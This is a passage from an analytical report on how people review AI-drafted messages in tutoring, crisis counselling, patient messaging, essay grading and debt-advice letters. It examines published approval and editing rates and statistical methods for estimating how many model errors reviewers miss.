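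Repeat requests are ambiguous in this way in other software too. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) describes a creative assistant whose users could search a gallery or ask for designs in a chat. They reformulated requests more often in the chat (44.4% against 33.1%), but mostly to adjust a result, for example by making it bluer. In the gallery, they usually searched again because the results were poor. The paper therefore counts failed searches and later corrections separately. A messaging service could similarly record whether a reviewer regenerated a draft to fix an error, change the tone or just see another version.

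DNV's help desk provides a rare regeneration figure from a working service. In May and June 2024, its experts could use GPT-3.5 to generate as many drafts as they liked for a new question, and the software showed each new draft below the earlier ones. Bach and colleagues found 7,061 cases with both a draft and a reply, and 4,647 of those (66%) had more than one draft. Regeneration was therefore normal there, but this doesn't mean that two-thirds of first drafts failed, since the experts could combine passages from several versions.

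Bach and colleagues compared drafts with replies only when the expert had stopped after one draft. They excluded the other 4,647 cases because they couldn't tell which draft the expert had used. The similarity scores therefore leave out most of the cases, probably including many in which the first draft had disappointed the expert.

The Tutor CoPilot papers do not report how often tutors edited suggestions before sending them, or how often they used the tool's button to regenerate them. Wang and colleagues define a "use" as opening the tool or choosing a different teaching strategy, and they had no data that distinguished between types of click. According to an earlier version of the paper (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), the log held the time of each request, the conversation before it, the strategy and the suggestion. Two suggestions for the same strategy within a few seconds might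 indicate a regeneration, but neither version gives a count of these.

Published regeneration rates are even scarcer for mandatory review. The British tutoring trial, for instance, lists no option for supervising tutors to ask for another draft. A useful rate would come from a live service that stores every draft and records why the reviewer asked for another and whether they then sent the new draft, edited it or gave up.

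## How often reviewers change drafts

Published editing rates vary widely. Mathematics tutors in a British trial sent about three-quarters of a model's drafts unchanged, while clinicians at Stanford and in New York left about four drafts in five unused. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the reviewers had to do and what the researchers counted.

### Mathematics tutoring

The British trial, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, is the most fully documented case of mandatory review. Google and Eedi, a company with an online mathematics platform for schools, ran the trial over seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The model was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching.

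When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered 91 of the pupils a pre-written hint and the other 74 a live chat. It randomly assigned each chat session to have a tutor either write the messages alone or check drafts from LearnLM. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, handled both kinds of session. They had to revise each draft until they would be satisfied sending it themselves.

LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts. Tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. If edits of one or two characters count as approvals, the approval rate is 76.4%. The median edit changed 59 characters, or about ten words.

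The researchers then sorted the edits by main purpose. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to suggest labels and refined these into categories, and two tutors checked the label on every edit. Pacing accounted for 44.3% of edits, factual or contextual clarity for 33.6%, and tone or persona for 19.5%.

Adjusting the pacing usually meant letting a pupil move on. In one case the pupil had chosen the right answer and LearnLM's draft asked them to explain why it was right. The tutor explained the step instead. All five tutors the researchers interviewed said that the questions were good teaching but that pupils who had finished wanted to leave. LearnLM's prompt probably contributed, because when a pupil knew the answer it allowed the model either to send them back to the lesson or to "dig deeper" in case they had guessed. The prompt also asked for "a creative variety of emojis", which tutors deleted. A better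 prompt might have prevented many of these edits without any change to the model.

The clarity category would cover about 311 edits, but many of the original drafts may have been correct and only unhelpful. In one example, LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 "tells you in this context", and the tutor changed the question to ask how many students were in the class.

Tutors who later reviewed the edits found no harmful content and five drafts with factual errors. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and another contained the word "triangle" in Chinese characters. The other three misstated a pupil's answer or a detail of the problem. The tutor corrected the highest common factor by changing one character, from 2 to 3, so the 76.4% figure includes this correction as an approval, along with all the emoji deletions.

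The paper reports the five factual errors as 0.1% of all drafts. But the tutors looked for errors only among the edited drafts, so any error that the original reviewer missed would be among the 2,691 that nobody rechecked. LearnLM may therefore have made more factual errors than the five that tutors caught.

Pupils did at least as well with reviewed drafts as with a tutor alone. The brackets below give 95% credible intervals, which are ranges with a 95% chance of containing the true value under the researchers' statistical model.

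- **Correcting the mistake on a second try:** 93.0% with LearnLM and a reviewer [90.4–95.3%], 91.2% with a tutor alone [88.5–93.6%] and 65.4% with a hint [63.8–66.9%].
- **Answering the first question on the next topic:** 66.2% with LearnLM and a reviewer [61.1–71.2%], 60.7% with a tutor alone [55.8–65.4%] and 56.2% with a hint [54.2–58.2%].

The 5.5-point advantage over tutors on the next topic is the more interesting result, but its interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so there may be no advantage. The analysis adjusts for each pupil's earlier performance, but the paper doesn't describe any adjustment for many sessions coming from the same 74 pupils, so the uncertainty may be even larger. However, some tutors said they had learned new ways of asking questions from LearnLM. If they used these when tutoring alone, the trial would understate the difference.

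No pupils received unreviewed drafts, so the trial can't tell us how much of the result was due to the reviewers.

### Crisis counselling

In *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) studied an Indian crisis hotline whose counsellors talk to people over WhatsApp. From March 2025, counsellors could ask a "copilot" for a draft at any point in a conversation. The draft appeared in a separate panel, and the counsellor could send, edit or reject it. The model wrote a draft only when asked, so a counsellor who expected a poor one could choose not to request it.

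In the first seven months, 108 counsellors using the copilot sent 94,209 messages. To study the edits, the researchers removed messages where the counsellor had rejected the draft, then those where the draft and the sent message had a BLEU score above 0.9, which they took to mean nothing substantial had changed. That left 27,778 messages with substantial edits.

The paper gives the share of messages without substantial edits as 70.5%, but this figure is safer to treat as an upper limit. The researchers kept 27,778 of the 94,209 messages, or 29.5%, so the 70.5% seems to be everything they removed, including the rejected drafts. The paper doesn't give the number of rejections. If there were 10,000, for example, counsellors would have sent only about 60% of the messages more or less as drafted.

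A small edit also lowers the BLEU score more in a short message than in a long one. Deleting an emoji from a draft as short as the earlier one about tablets would count as a substantial edit, but deleting "not" from the middle of a 60-word draft would not, because the score would still be about 0.96. The researchers inspected messages above the threshold and found that these typically had only very minor edits, though a few important corrections could still be among them.

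OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sorted the 27,778 edited messages into categories, and the researchers checked a random subset. A message could belong to more than one category:

- 55.0% had a question removed
- 33.5% had a statement of empathy removed
- 25.7% had a question changed
- 16.5% became more specific
- 7.5% had empathy added

(The counts beside these percentages imply a total of about 27,000, so the model may have failed to classify a few hundred messages. The percentages would be only slightly lower with the full total.)

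Researchers who watched counsellors work saw some remove or soften early questions so that the client could lead the conversation and trust could build. One counsellor complained that the copilot moved on to coping mechanisms "way too soon", but others liked its questions.

The cuts to empathy are harder to explain, because empathetic wording was the benefit counsellors most often volunteered in a survey. Repetition may be the reason. It was their most common complaint, mentioned by 23.2% of the 56 respondents, and a comforting sentence can sound mechanical when it is repeated. Counsellors removed empathy from fewer than 10% of all 94,209 messages, so most of them may have been happy with it most of the time.

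Some respondents (17.9%) also complained of missing context. In one of the paper's examples, a counsellor added that there seemed to be a network problem. In another, the counsellor added that they had read the client's earlier messages.

None of the named categories covered corrections of false or dangerous statements. Those corrections would have fallen under "other", which held 3.6% of edited messages, or under a label such as "more specific". The analysis therefore describes counsellors' style but can't show how often they made safety corrections.

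Individual habits also varied a lot. Of the 20 counsellors interviewed, 13 said they usually or always edited drafts, yet only 29.5% of messages had substantial edits. A few heavy users might explain the gap if they edit less than others, since they would lower the overall rate even if most counsellors edit often. By March 2026, two of the counsellors whom the researchers interviewed or shadowed had each requested more than 10,000 drafts, while several others had requested fewer than 100.

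### Patient messages

In the Stanford pilot, clinicians started from a draft in an average of 20% of the replies for which one was available. Garcia and colleagues calculated this figure as the mean of 162 clinicians' individual use rates. The eight primary care pharmacists had the highest average, at 44%, and the four primary care nurses had the lowest, at 11%. Primary care physicians and advanced practice practitioners (a group that includes nurse practitioners) averaged 15%. Gastroenterology nurses averaged 29%, so the low rate among primary care nurses did not extend to all nurses.

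Averaging clinicians' individual usage rates gives a pharmacist who had 17 drafts the same weight as a nurse who had 190. The average clinician had 59.4 drafts available and used 8.6 of them, so the pooled rate was about 14%. Pooling reduces the rate for the four primary care nurses from 11% to 5%. The ten gastroenterology nurses together used about 450 drafts, roughly a third of all those used in the pilot.

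A New York health system had a similar result over a longer period. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. When the software showed them a draft, they started from it 19.4% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Use rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians, as the team improved the prompts.

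Better prompts may well have caused that rise, but staff were also getting used to the tool. At UW Health, rewriting the prompts reduced thumbs-down ratings without changing how often physicians used the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that use later rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, after 17 nurses had joined. The rate of use can evidently depend as much on who uses the software as on the software itself.

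The New York system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that got no reply. Some of these were presumably thank-you notes, or questions that staff settled by phone. If the 19.4% applies only to messages that got a reply, staff used about 4% of all the drafts the system wrote. An unused reply to a thank-you note clutters the inbox, although it doesn't mean the model is bad.

Quality mattered when staff chose which drafts to use. Staff in New York preferred shorter, more readable and more informative drafts. Physicians tended to prefer concise, neutral text, while support staff were more receptive to warmth. At Stanford, Chen and colleagues' automated checker flagged a lack of empathy 4 percentage points less often in used drafts than in discarded ones.

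Clinicians sent few model-written drafts unchanged. At UW Health, only 2.6% of drafts were used with little or no editing. In the live pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians almost always needed to edit drafts before sending them.

Use rates vary between deployments. A Dutch hospital reported a rate of 58%, while another American deployment, with 21,323 drafts, had a rate of only 12%.

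### Essay comments, letters and reports

One tool can produce several very different rates, as a University of Michigan study shows. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested software that helped 11 teaching assistants comment on economics essays by 354 students. GPT-4o judged whether each essay met each item in the marking guide and drafted a comment for each item. The judgment stood unless the teaching assistant changed it, but the comment box stayed empty until the teaching assistant inserted the model's comment or one from an earlier year, or wrote a new one.

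The assistants kept 21,523 of the model's judgments (88.7%) and reversed 2,747. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* describes this as agreement with about 88% of the judgments. The rate covers the model's judgments, but students received comments, so it doesn't measure how often the assistants accepted messages.

Of the 6,121 comments that the assistants sent, 51.3% started from the model's text and about 22% from an old comment. The assistants edited 806 (18%) of the comments that started from either source. The software drafted comments for 24,853 marking items, and the assistants inserted 3,141 of those drafts, or about 13%. They did not have to comment on every item, so not all of the unused drafts were failures.

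Some of the assistants' edits added hints, because the model had been told not to give away the answer and could be too vague for a student who was nearly right. Others cut explanations that a busy student would skip. When a student had missed a whole concept, assistants sometimes replaced several small comments with a single broader one. They asked for a new draft only 230 times, and such requests were far rarer than at DNV's help desk. One assistant said it was "just easier for me to type it in".

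Students who got this feedback scored about 5 percentage points higher on their revisions, as graded by GPT-4o, but did no better on a later test of what they had learned.

Money Advice Trust, the charity that runs Britain's National Debtline, tried using a model to draft a longer kind of message, the letter that sets out the advice a client was given on a call. The charity gave the model the call transcript, the client's details, an example of an excellent letter and the relevant standards. Its *Using AI to personalise customers' “Confirmation of Advice” letters* (2026) describes two pilots, with 20 advisers in each, which produced 191 and 370 letters.

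Advisers rated over 45% of the letters as ready to send unchanged and a further 47% as needing less than two or three minutes of editing. These ratings don't record what advisers sent, and people may be more generous or stricter when rating a letter than when sending it to a client.

"Minimal edits" could include serious corrections. In the second pilot, advisers said that 18.9% of letters did not correctly repeat the advice they had given, down from 27.2% in the first. They rated only 7.3% as unsuitable even after a quick edit, so more than one letter in ten misreported the advice and still counted as ready or quickly fixable. A wrong instruction about which debt to pay first might take ten seconds to correct but could do a lot of damage if nobody noticed it. Joseph (2026), in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters*, writes for the charity that outputs "must always be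 reviewed", although its slides still list the level of human oversight as an open question.

It is also hard to say what counts as a small edit in reports from a cybersecurity team. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes analysts who received a drafted closing report for each of 108 security tickets. They used 35 drafts word for word and wrote 10 reports from scratch. The median report kept 96.7% of the draft, and the paper concludes that analysts "do not edit drafts often". But if every edit counts, however small, they changed or replaced 68% of the drafts. When analysts used part of a draft, they most often kept the analysis but removed the recommended action, which may be the part that matters most to the reader.

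### Why the rates differ

The results look less contradictory beside the arrangement and the denominator:

| Setting | Arrangement | What the percentage is a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British tutoring | Mandatory review | 3,617 drafts | 74.4% sent unchanged; 76.4% with at most two characters changed |
| Indian crisis hotline | Optional drafts, written on request | 94,209 messages from counsellors using the copilot | At most 70.5% without substantial edits |
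| Stanford patient messages | Optional drafts | Replies with a draft available, averaged over 162 clinicians | 20% started from the draft |
| New York patient messages | Optional drafts | Cases where the software showed a draft | 19.4% started from the draft |
| Michigan essay judgments | Judgment stands unless changed | 24,270 judgments | 88.7% kept |
| Michigan essay comments | Optional drafts | 6,121 comments sent | 51.3% started from the model's text |
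| Debt advice letters | Advisers' ratings in pilots | Letters generated | Over 45% ready unchanged; 47% needing minimal edits |
| Security reports | Optional drafts | 108 reports | 32% used word for word |

How review was arranged probably explains much of the gap between tutors and clinicians. Tutors had to deal with every draft, and approving one took the least effort. A physician could type a short reply such as "Yes, that's fine, see you Tuesday" faster than they could read a long draft. Supervisors' 80% approval rate for Caddy and the doubtful 69% for the replies to scammers also come from services where a person looked at every draft.

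The Michigan study comes closest to comparing defaults within one tool. Judgments stood unless an assistant changed them, and 88.7% were kept. The same assistants, working on the same essays, had to insert comments themselves and did so for about 13% of them. Judging and commenting are different tasks, so the default can't explain the whole gap. Still, a service could raise its acceptance rate by making drafts easier to accept, without improving them.

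The hotline is an apparent exception, since its drafts were optional and its rate was high. Its counsellors had usually decided they wanted help before the model wrote anything, whereas the hospital systems wrote drafts whether or not anyone wanted them.

How often reviewers change drafts also depends on how much context the model has. LearnLM's prompt contained most of what a good reply depended on: the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, which Eedi had already matched to each wrong option. A reply to a patient can depend on years of records, but Stanford's model had only the last clinic note and a few other facts. The model assessed in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* was given a patient's medicines but no clinic notes. Of 139 replies to general messages, 40% had a weakness in how they delivered information and 37% in how they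 gathered it, for instance by failing to ask a suitable follow-up question.

Clearer instructions can reduce corrections without a new model. On first drafts, assistants at Michigan reversed 4.74 judgments per essay in the first assignment and 0.67 in the second. Lu and colleagues credit more explicit marking criteria, such as a list of the policies a student could propose instead of a reference to those "discussed in class". But the essay topic also changed, and different assistants used the tool because the two groups swapped between assignments.

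More context doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. In the second pilot, the debt-advice model had the full call transcript but still misreported the advice in almost a fifth of the letters.

Long texts are also less likely to survive unchanged. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of needing an edit, a two-sentence chat message would go out unchanged 90% of the time, and a 20-sentence letter only 36% of the time. On this assumption, the debt letters, 45% of which went out unchanged, could be better written sentence by sentence than the tutoring drafts, 74% of which did. Tutors also had the advantage of a subject in which most questions have one right answer.

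The effect of newer models is the hardest to isolate, because none of the studies in the table changed only the model in a live service. Stanford's 2023 pilot used GPT-4, and the Michigan and Eedi studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, all far behind today's. Lu and colleagues compared three models offline against an expert's 2,100 judgments on 60 essays. GPT-4o matched the expert 84.6% of the time, GPT-5 85.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 85.7%. The small gain may mean that many of the remaining disagreements came from ambiguous criteria, where there is no clear answer for a more capable model to find.

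Plain factual errors have probably become rarer since these studies, but many of the edits had other causes. One of Eedi's tutors liked to greet pupils she had already helped, and LearnLM could not do so because its prompt had no record of earlier sessions. A newer model would have the same problem unless its prompt included that record.

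## What editing rates reveal about reliability

The editing rate is the share of drafts that reviewers change. It includes changes made for taste, such as a tutor deleting an emoji, along with corrections of errors, such as a nurse fixing a wrong dose. It excludes errors that reviewers overlook, because the log records those drafts as approved.

### Same editing rate, different error rates

As before, a share *p* of drafts contain an error, and reviewers correct a share *d* of those. They also change a share *s* of the correct drafts, for tone, length or personal preference, so

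**editing rate = p × d + (1 − p) × s**

Suppose a parcel company and a benefits advice line both review every message their language models draft. The parcel company's model rarely makes mistakes, and its reviewers catch most of them. The advice line's model makes many more mistakes, most of which its reviewers miss.

| | Parcel company | Benefits advice line |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error (p) | 1% | 20% |
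| Errors that reviewers catch (d) | 90% | 35% |
| Correct drafts that reviewers change anyway (s) | 25% | 23% |
| Editing rate | 25.7% | 25.4% |
| Sent messages that still contain an error, p × (1 − d) | 0.1% | 13% |

The advice line and the parcel company have almost identical editing rates, but an error is 130 times as likely to reach the advice line's clients. Corrections account for less than one percentage point of the parcel company's 25.7% editing rate.

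The equation assumes that reviewers who miss an error leave the draft unchanged. If they changed those drafts for style as often as they change correct ones, the advice line's editing rate would be 3 points higher, but the same number of errors would get through.

An editing rate of 25% is compatible with any error rate. The model might make no mistakes while reviewers restyle a quarter of its drafts, or it might make a mistake in every draft while reviewers catch only a quarter of them.

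Statisticians know this equation from imperfect medical tests, which flag some healthy people and miss some sick ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers. Solving it for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978:

**p = (editing rate − s) ÷ (d − s)**

The formula gives the right error rate only if the service knows d and s accurately. If the parcel company's manager thought s was 23% instead of 25%, the formula would give a p of 4%, four times its true value. At the advice line, d and s are only 12 percentage points apart, so a one-point mistake in the editing rate would change the estimate of p by about 8 points. If d and s were equal, the editing rate would provide no information about p.

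*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two rates for AI graders from a calibration set, a group of examples whose correct grades are known. A messaging service would need a similar set, because its log doesn't show which approved drafts were wrong.

An editing rate of zero doesn't show that a model is reliable. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects. The gate could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so it missed ordinary mistakes such as a wrong basket. Similarly, a reviewer who approved every draft without reading it would have an editing rate of zero, whatever the model wrote.

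### The tutoring trial's five errors

In the British tutoring trial, tutors changed 926 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts, or 25.6%. Five of those changes corrected known factual errors, so treating the editing rate as an error rate would overstate the known errors by a factor of about 185.

That ratio depends on what counts as an error. About 311 of the edits improved factual or contextual clarity. If all of them fixed something that mattered to the pupil, the ratio would be about 3.

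The five corrections changed 1, 3, 4, 9 and 59 characters. Someone who checked only edits longer than the median edit length of 59 characters would have missed all five.

The trial's published error rate has the opposite weakness because the search for errors covered only the edited drafts. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* is not entirely clear on this point. Its results section opens with an audit of the "full corpus" of drafts, but according to its methods section, the researchers looked for errors only among the edited drafts and just counted the 2,691 approved ones.

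The published figure of 0.1% is a lower bound on the share of drafts with factual errors, because it counts only the errors that tutors caught. The paper gives no figure for the share they caught. If tutors caught 90% of the errors, LearnLM made five or six. If they caught half, it made ten, and if they caught a fifth, it made 25, or 0.7% of drafts.

Qualified teachers checking school mathematics seem unlikely to miss nearly all errors. However, 82.4% of them chose "supporting several students at once" as the way LearnLM helped most, so they may not have given every draft their full attention.

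Google and Eedi could settle much of this by rereading a random sample of approved drafts, since the platform stored every draft. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the standard rule that showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below *q* takes about 3 ÷ *q* checks that find no errors. If someone reread 300 randomly chosen approved drafts and found no errors, the error rate among all approved drafts would probably be below 1%, but up to about 25 errors could still have been missed.

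### When the editing rate falls

The editing rate may fall because the model has improved, but also because reviewers have become tired or too trusting, the messages have become easier, or reviewers have come to like the model's style. The table uses an invented service as a baseline and shows how each change could affect it.

| What changed | p | d | s | Editing rate | Sent messages with an error |
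|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23.0% | 1.0% |
| Better model | 1% | 80% | 20% | 20.6% | 0.2% |
| Tired or trusting reviewers | 5% | 50% | 10% | 12.0% | 2.5% |
| Easier messages | 2% | 80% | 15% | 16.3% | 0.4% |
| Reviewers adopt the model's style | 5% | 80% | 10% | 13.5% | 1.0% |

Cutting the model's errors by four-fifths lowers the editing rate by less than three percentage points, because most edits don't correct errors. When reviewers are tired, the rate falls much further, even though they let through two and a half times as many errors. Anyone tracking only the editing rate would mistake this for the biggest improvement.

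Other data can help to tell these explanations apart:

- **A better model:** run the old and new models on the same stored messages, and have experts grade the drafts without knowing which model wrote them.
- **Tired or trusting reviewers:** plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch fewer of them than before. Shorter reading times, or more approvals late in a shift, would also be a warning.
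- **Easier messages:** compare editing rates within the same topic and length of message. If the rate is steady within each group, only the mix has changed.
- **Adopted style:** look at messages that reviewers write without a draft. If these have come to resemble the model's writing, as may have happened with some of Eedi's tutors, reviewers have less reason to edit it.

A study of programmers shows how hard it can be to separate these explanations. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents in the first seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

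Yu and colleagues tested several explanations for the rise in approval. The proposed changes did not get smaller, so easier work was probably not the cause. Approval was more closely linked to a reviewer's experience than to the calendar date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. But experience and date are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience over time. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. That pattern would also appear if the agents' code had improved, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of its quality.

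They consider habituation the most likely explanation, mainly because reviewers commented less as they approved more. The evidence looks more mixed after a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, in which Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) found that the comments reviewers did write stayed about as varied and specific as before. Each reviewer's style changed differently, and changes in approval tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were. A manager looking for carelessness in the wording of edits might therefore miss it or notice it too late.

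Lijo isolated the effect of trust by keeping the drafts the same, but used AI reviewers, so the result may not carry over to people. The reviewers checked short financial briefs that each contained nine figures, and 30% of the briefs had a wrong one. When Lijo told the reviewers that only 3% did, they looked up about seven fewer figures per brief than when they knew the true rate, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. Every reviewer that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it. If people behave similarly, a log of which records a reviewer opens could be a better sign of careful checking than the number of edits.

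### Selection by regeneration

Some reviewers reject drafts and ask for new ones until they get one that looks right. Suppose they never edit, and reject a share d of erroneous drafts and a share s of correct ones. The share of errors among the drafts they accept is then

**p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − s)]**

At the benefits advice line, 13 in every 100 drafts would be wrong but accepted, and 61.6 would be correct and accepted, so errors would make up 17.4% of accepted drafts (13 ÷ 74.6). This is slightly below the original 20%. It is higher than the 13% that remained when reviewers corrected the errors they found, because a regenerated draft has the same 20% chance of containing an error. At the parcel company, errors would make up about 0.13% of accepted drafts.

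More attempts don't help. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) notes that with unlimited attempts, the share of final answers that are correct approaches the checker's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. For the advice line, that limit is 82.6%.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a simpler version of the formula. A check multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by (1 − s) ÷ (1 − d), where s is the share of correct drafts rejected and d is the share of erroneous drafts rejected. The advice line starts with four correct drafts for every wrong one, and review raises that to about 4.7 among accepted drafts. Review would improve nothing if reviewers rejected correct and erroneous drafts equally often, and if they rejected correct drafts more often, accepted drafts would be worse on average than the drafts they started with.

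Review can make plausible errors more common even while it removes most obvious ones. Suppose 10% of drafts have an obvious fault, such as the wrong name, and another 10% leave out a warning. Reviewers reject 95% of the drafts with obvious faults, 10% of those with a missing warning, and 20% of the correct ones. Among accepted drafts, obvious faults fall from 10% to 0.7%, but missing warnings rise from 10% to 12.2%. The drafts seem to the reviewer to be improving, but the recipient is more likely to get a message without the warning than if the reviewer had accepted the first draft.

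Chen and colleagues found a similar, tentative pattern in the drafts that Stanford clinicians used, although those clinicians were choosing whether to use a draft, not regenerating it.

Regeneration helps even less when errors are concentrated in hard messages. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this by dividing tasks into easy and hard ones. Suppose the advice line's model gets 5% of drafts wrong for four-fifths of messages and 80% wrong for the rest. Its overall error rate is still 20%, but regeneration reduces it only to 18.8%. For a hard message, the next draft will probably be wrong too, and each wrong draft is another chance for the reviewer to accept a mistake.

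### Rechecking and planting errors

The most direct way to estimate p is to have another expert recheck a random sample of approved drafts. Suppose reviewers approve 750 of 1,000 drafts and correct errors in 40 of the others. The expert rechecks 150 approved drafts and finds errors in six, which suggests that about 30 of the 750 contain errors. The service can then estimate that 70 of the 1,000 drafts contained errors (p = 7%) and that reviewers caught 40 of those 70 (d = 57%).

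But six errors is a small number. The 95% confidence interval for errors in the approved drafts runs from about 11 to 64, so d could be anywhere from 38% to 78%.

The expert should not know which drafts the reviewer approved, since an approval may make a draft seem safer. The service can conceal the approvals by mixing in the original versions of some edited drafts. Rechecking the edited messages as sent would also reveal cases where a reviewer improved the tone but missed an error, or added one. The expert will miss some errors too, and experts may disagree about what counts as an error, as the Mayo Clinic's raters did about correctness.

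When natural errors are too rare to show how well reviewers catch them, a service can plant known errors in drafts that experts have already verified. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends also recording how often reviewers object to clean drafts. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would appear to catch every error. In a live service, the software must block any planted error that a reviewer approves.

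The Rogan–Gladen formula estimates the share of drafts with errors by correcting reviewers' overall objection rate for missed errors and mistaken objections. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's assessments of teaching videos objected to 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct outputs. If a messaging service's reviewers had those rates and objected to 15% of live drafts, the estimated share with errors would be about (15 − 10) ÷ (44 − 10), or 15%.

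A test that uses planted errors needs to be fairly large. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate could be from about 40% to 60%. They may also be more alert if they know they are being tested.

Planted errors can easily be too obvious. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors inserted into psychology papers. AI systems found the first set so easily that the test was useless. Making better errors required deleting text, in one case the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. Gan and Gan point out that planted errors measure only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error in the test. A hospital that planted only wrong doses would learn little about whether its reviewers notice missing warnings.

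### Two independent reviewers

A service can also estimate how many errors remain undiscovered by having two people check the same drafts separately. Suppose the drafts contain at most one error each. Amira finds 20 errors and Joe finds 15, and ten of these are the same. Together they have found 25. Joe found half of Amira's errors, so if he is equally good at finding the rest, his 15 are half of the total:

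**estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30**

About five errors therefore escaped both of them. If they checked 500 drafts, the estimate of p is 30 ÷ 500, or 6%.

*Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) attributes this formula for proofreaders to the mathematician George Pólya. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the older method behind it, capture-recapture, to an 1896 estimate of the fish migrating into a Danish fjord. They note that it works for any search by two or more people, but found that widely used versions of the estimate are often too low. The uncertainty is also large with numbers as small as Amira's and Joe's. The Chapman estimator, a common variant, gives a total of 29.5, with a 95% interval that extends to about 36.

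The method assumes independence, meaning that Joe is no more likely to find an error because Amira found it. This assumption fails if he reads her notes, or if they share training and blind spots. It also fails if some errors are easier to see than others, which is nearly always true. Both reviewers then find the same easy errors, so the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. For this reason, *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which applies the method to two automated searches, treats its result as a diagnostic instead of a true total.

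The underestimate can be severe. Suppose there are 60 errors, of which 30 are visible and 30 are missing warnings that neither reviewer would notice. Amira finds two-thirds of the visible errors and Joe independently finds half. On average they would find 20 and 15, with ten in common, as before. The formula still gives a total of 30, which implies that they missed five errors, when they actually missed 35.

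Dependence can also raise the estimate. If Amira concentrates on medicines and Joe on appointments, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they find nearly all of them. The estimate of missed errors would then be far too high.

A third reviewer of the same kind won't reveal the missing warnings. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses AI-drafted legal documents, points out that finding an omission means redoing the work. In a hospital, an expert could answer a sample of patients' messages from the record, without seeing the drafts, and then compare the answers with the drafts. This is slow, but it can show that a draft left out something the patient needed to know.

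### Finding weak topics and planning work

Editing rates are much easier to collect than error rates, and they help identify which kinds of draft make work for reviewers. If reviewers edit 15% of drafts about appointments and 60% of those about medicines, the prompt for medicines is the obvious one to improve first.

Editing rates are safest to compare when the reviewers are the same. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which software drafted notes from recorded consultations. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. The typical share was 34.4% for ear, nose and throat notes and 8.3% for family practice, but a few heavy editors could have caused part of that gap.

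Edits are more informative when sorted by their effect. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes that software record whether an edit preserved the draft's intent. Suppose reviewers at an insurer often change drafts about one policy clause. If they keep the decision and rewrite the explanation, the template probably needs revising. If they reverse the decision, the clause may be ambiguous, or the model may lack information about the claim.

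Recurring edits can suggest improvements to the prompt. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often replaced definite diagnoses with more cautious wording and added specialist terms. A hospital could add instructions for both, then check whether clinicians make those edits less often.

Editing rates also help with staffing. Suppose a service reviews 400 drafts a day, and its log records 20 seconds for each approval and 90 for each edit. At an editing rate of 25%, the reviewers need about four hours and ten minutes. At 40%, they need five hours and twenty minutes. This calculation works whether an edit fixes an error or removes an emoji, as long as the log includes the time it took.

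## How many errors reviewers miss

Few published tests measure how many planted errors reviewers catch, and the results are not encouraging. In the test closest to ordinary pre-send review, at most 35% of the physicians caught any given planted error.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory ran this test with 20 practising primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, each physician reviewed and edited 18 model-written replies to common patient messages. Four of the replies contained a serious error:

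- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

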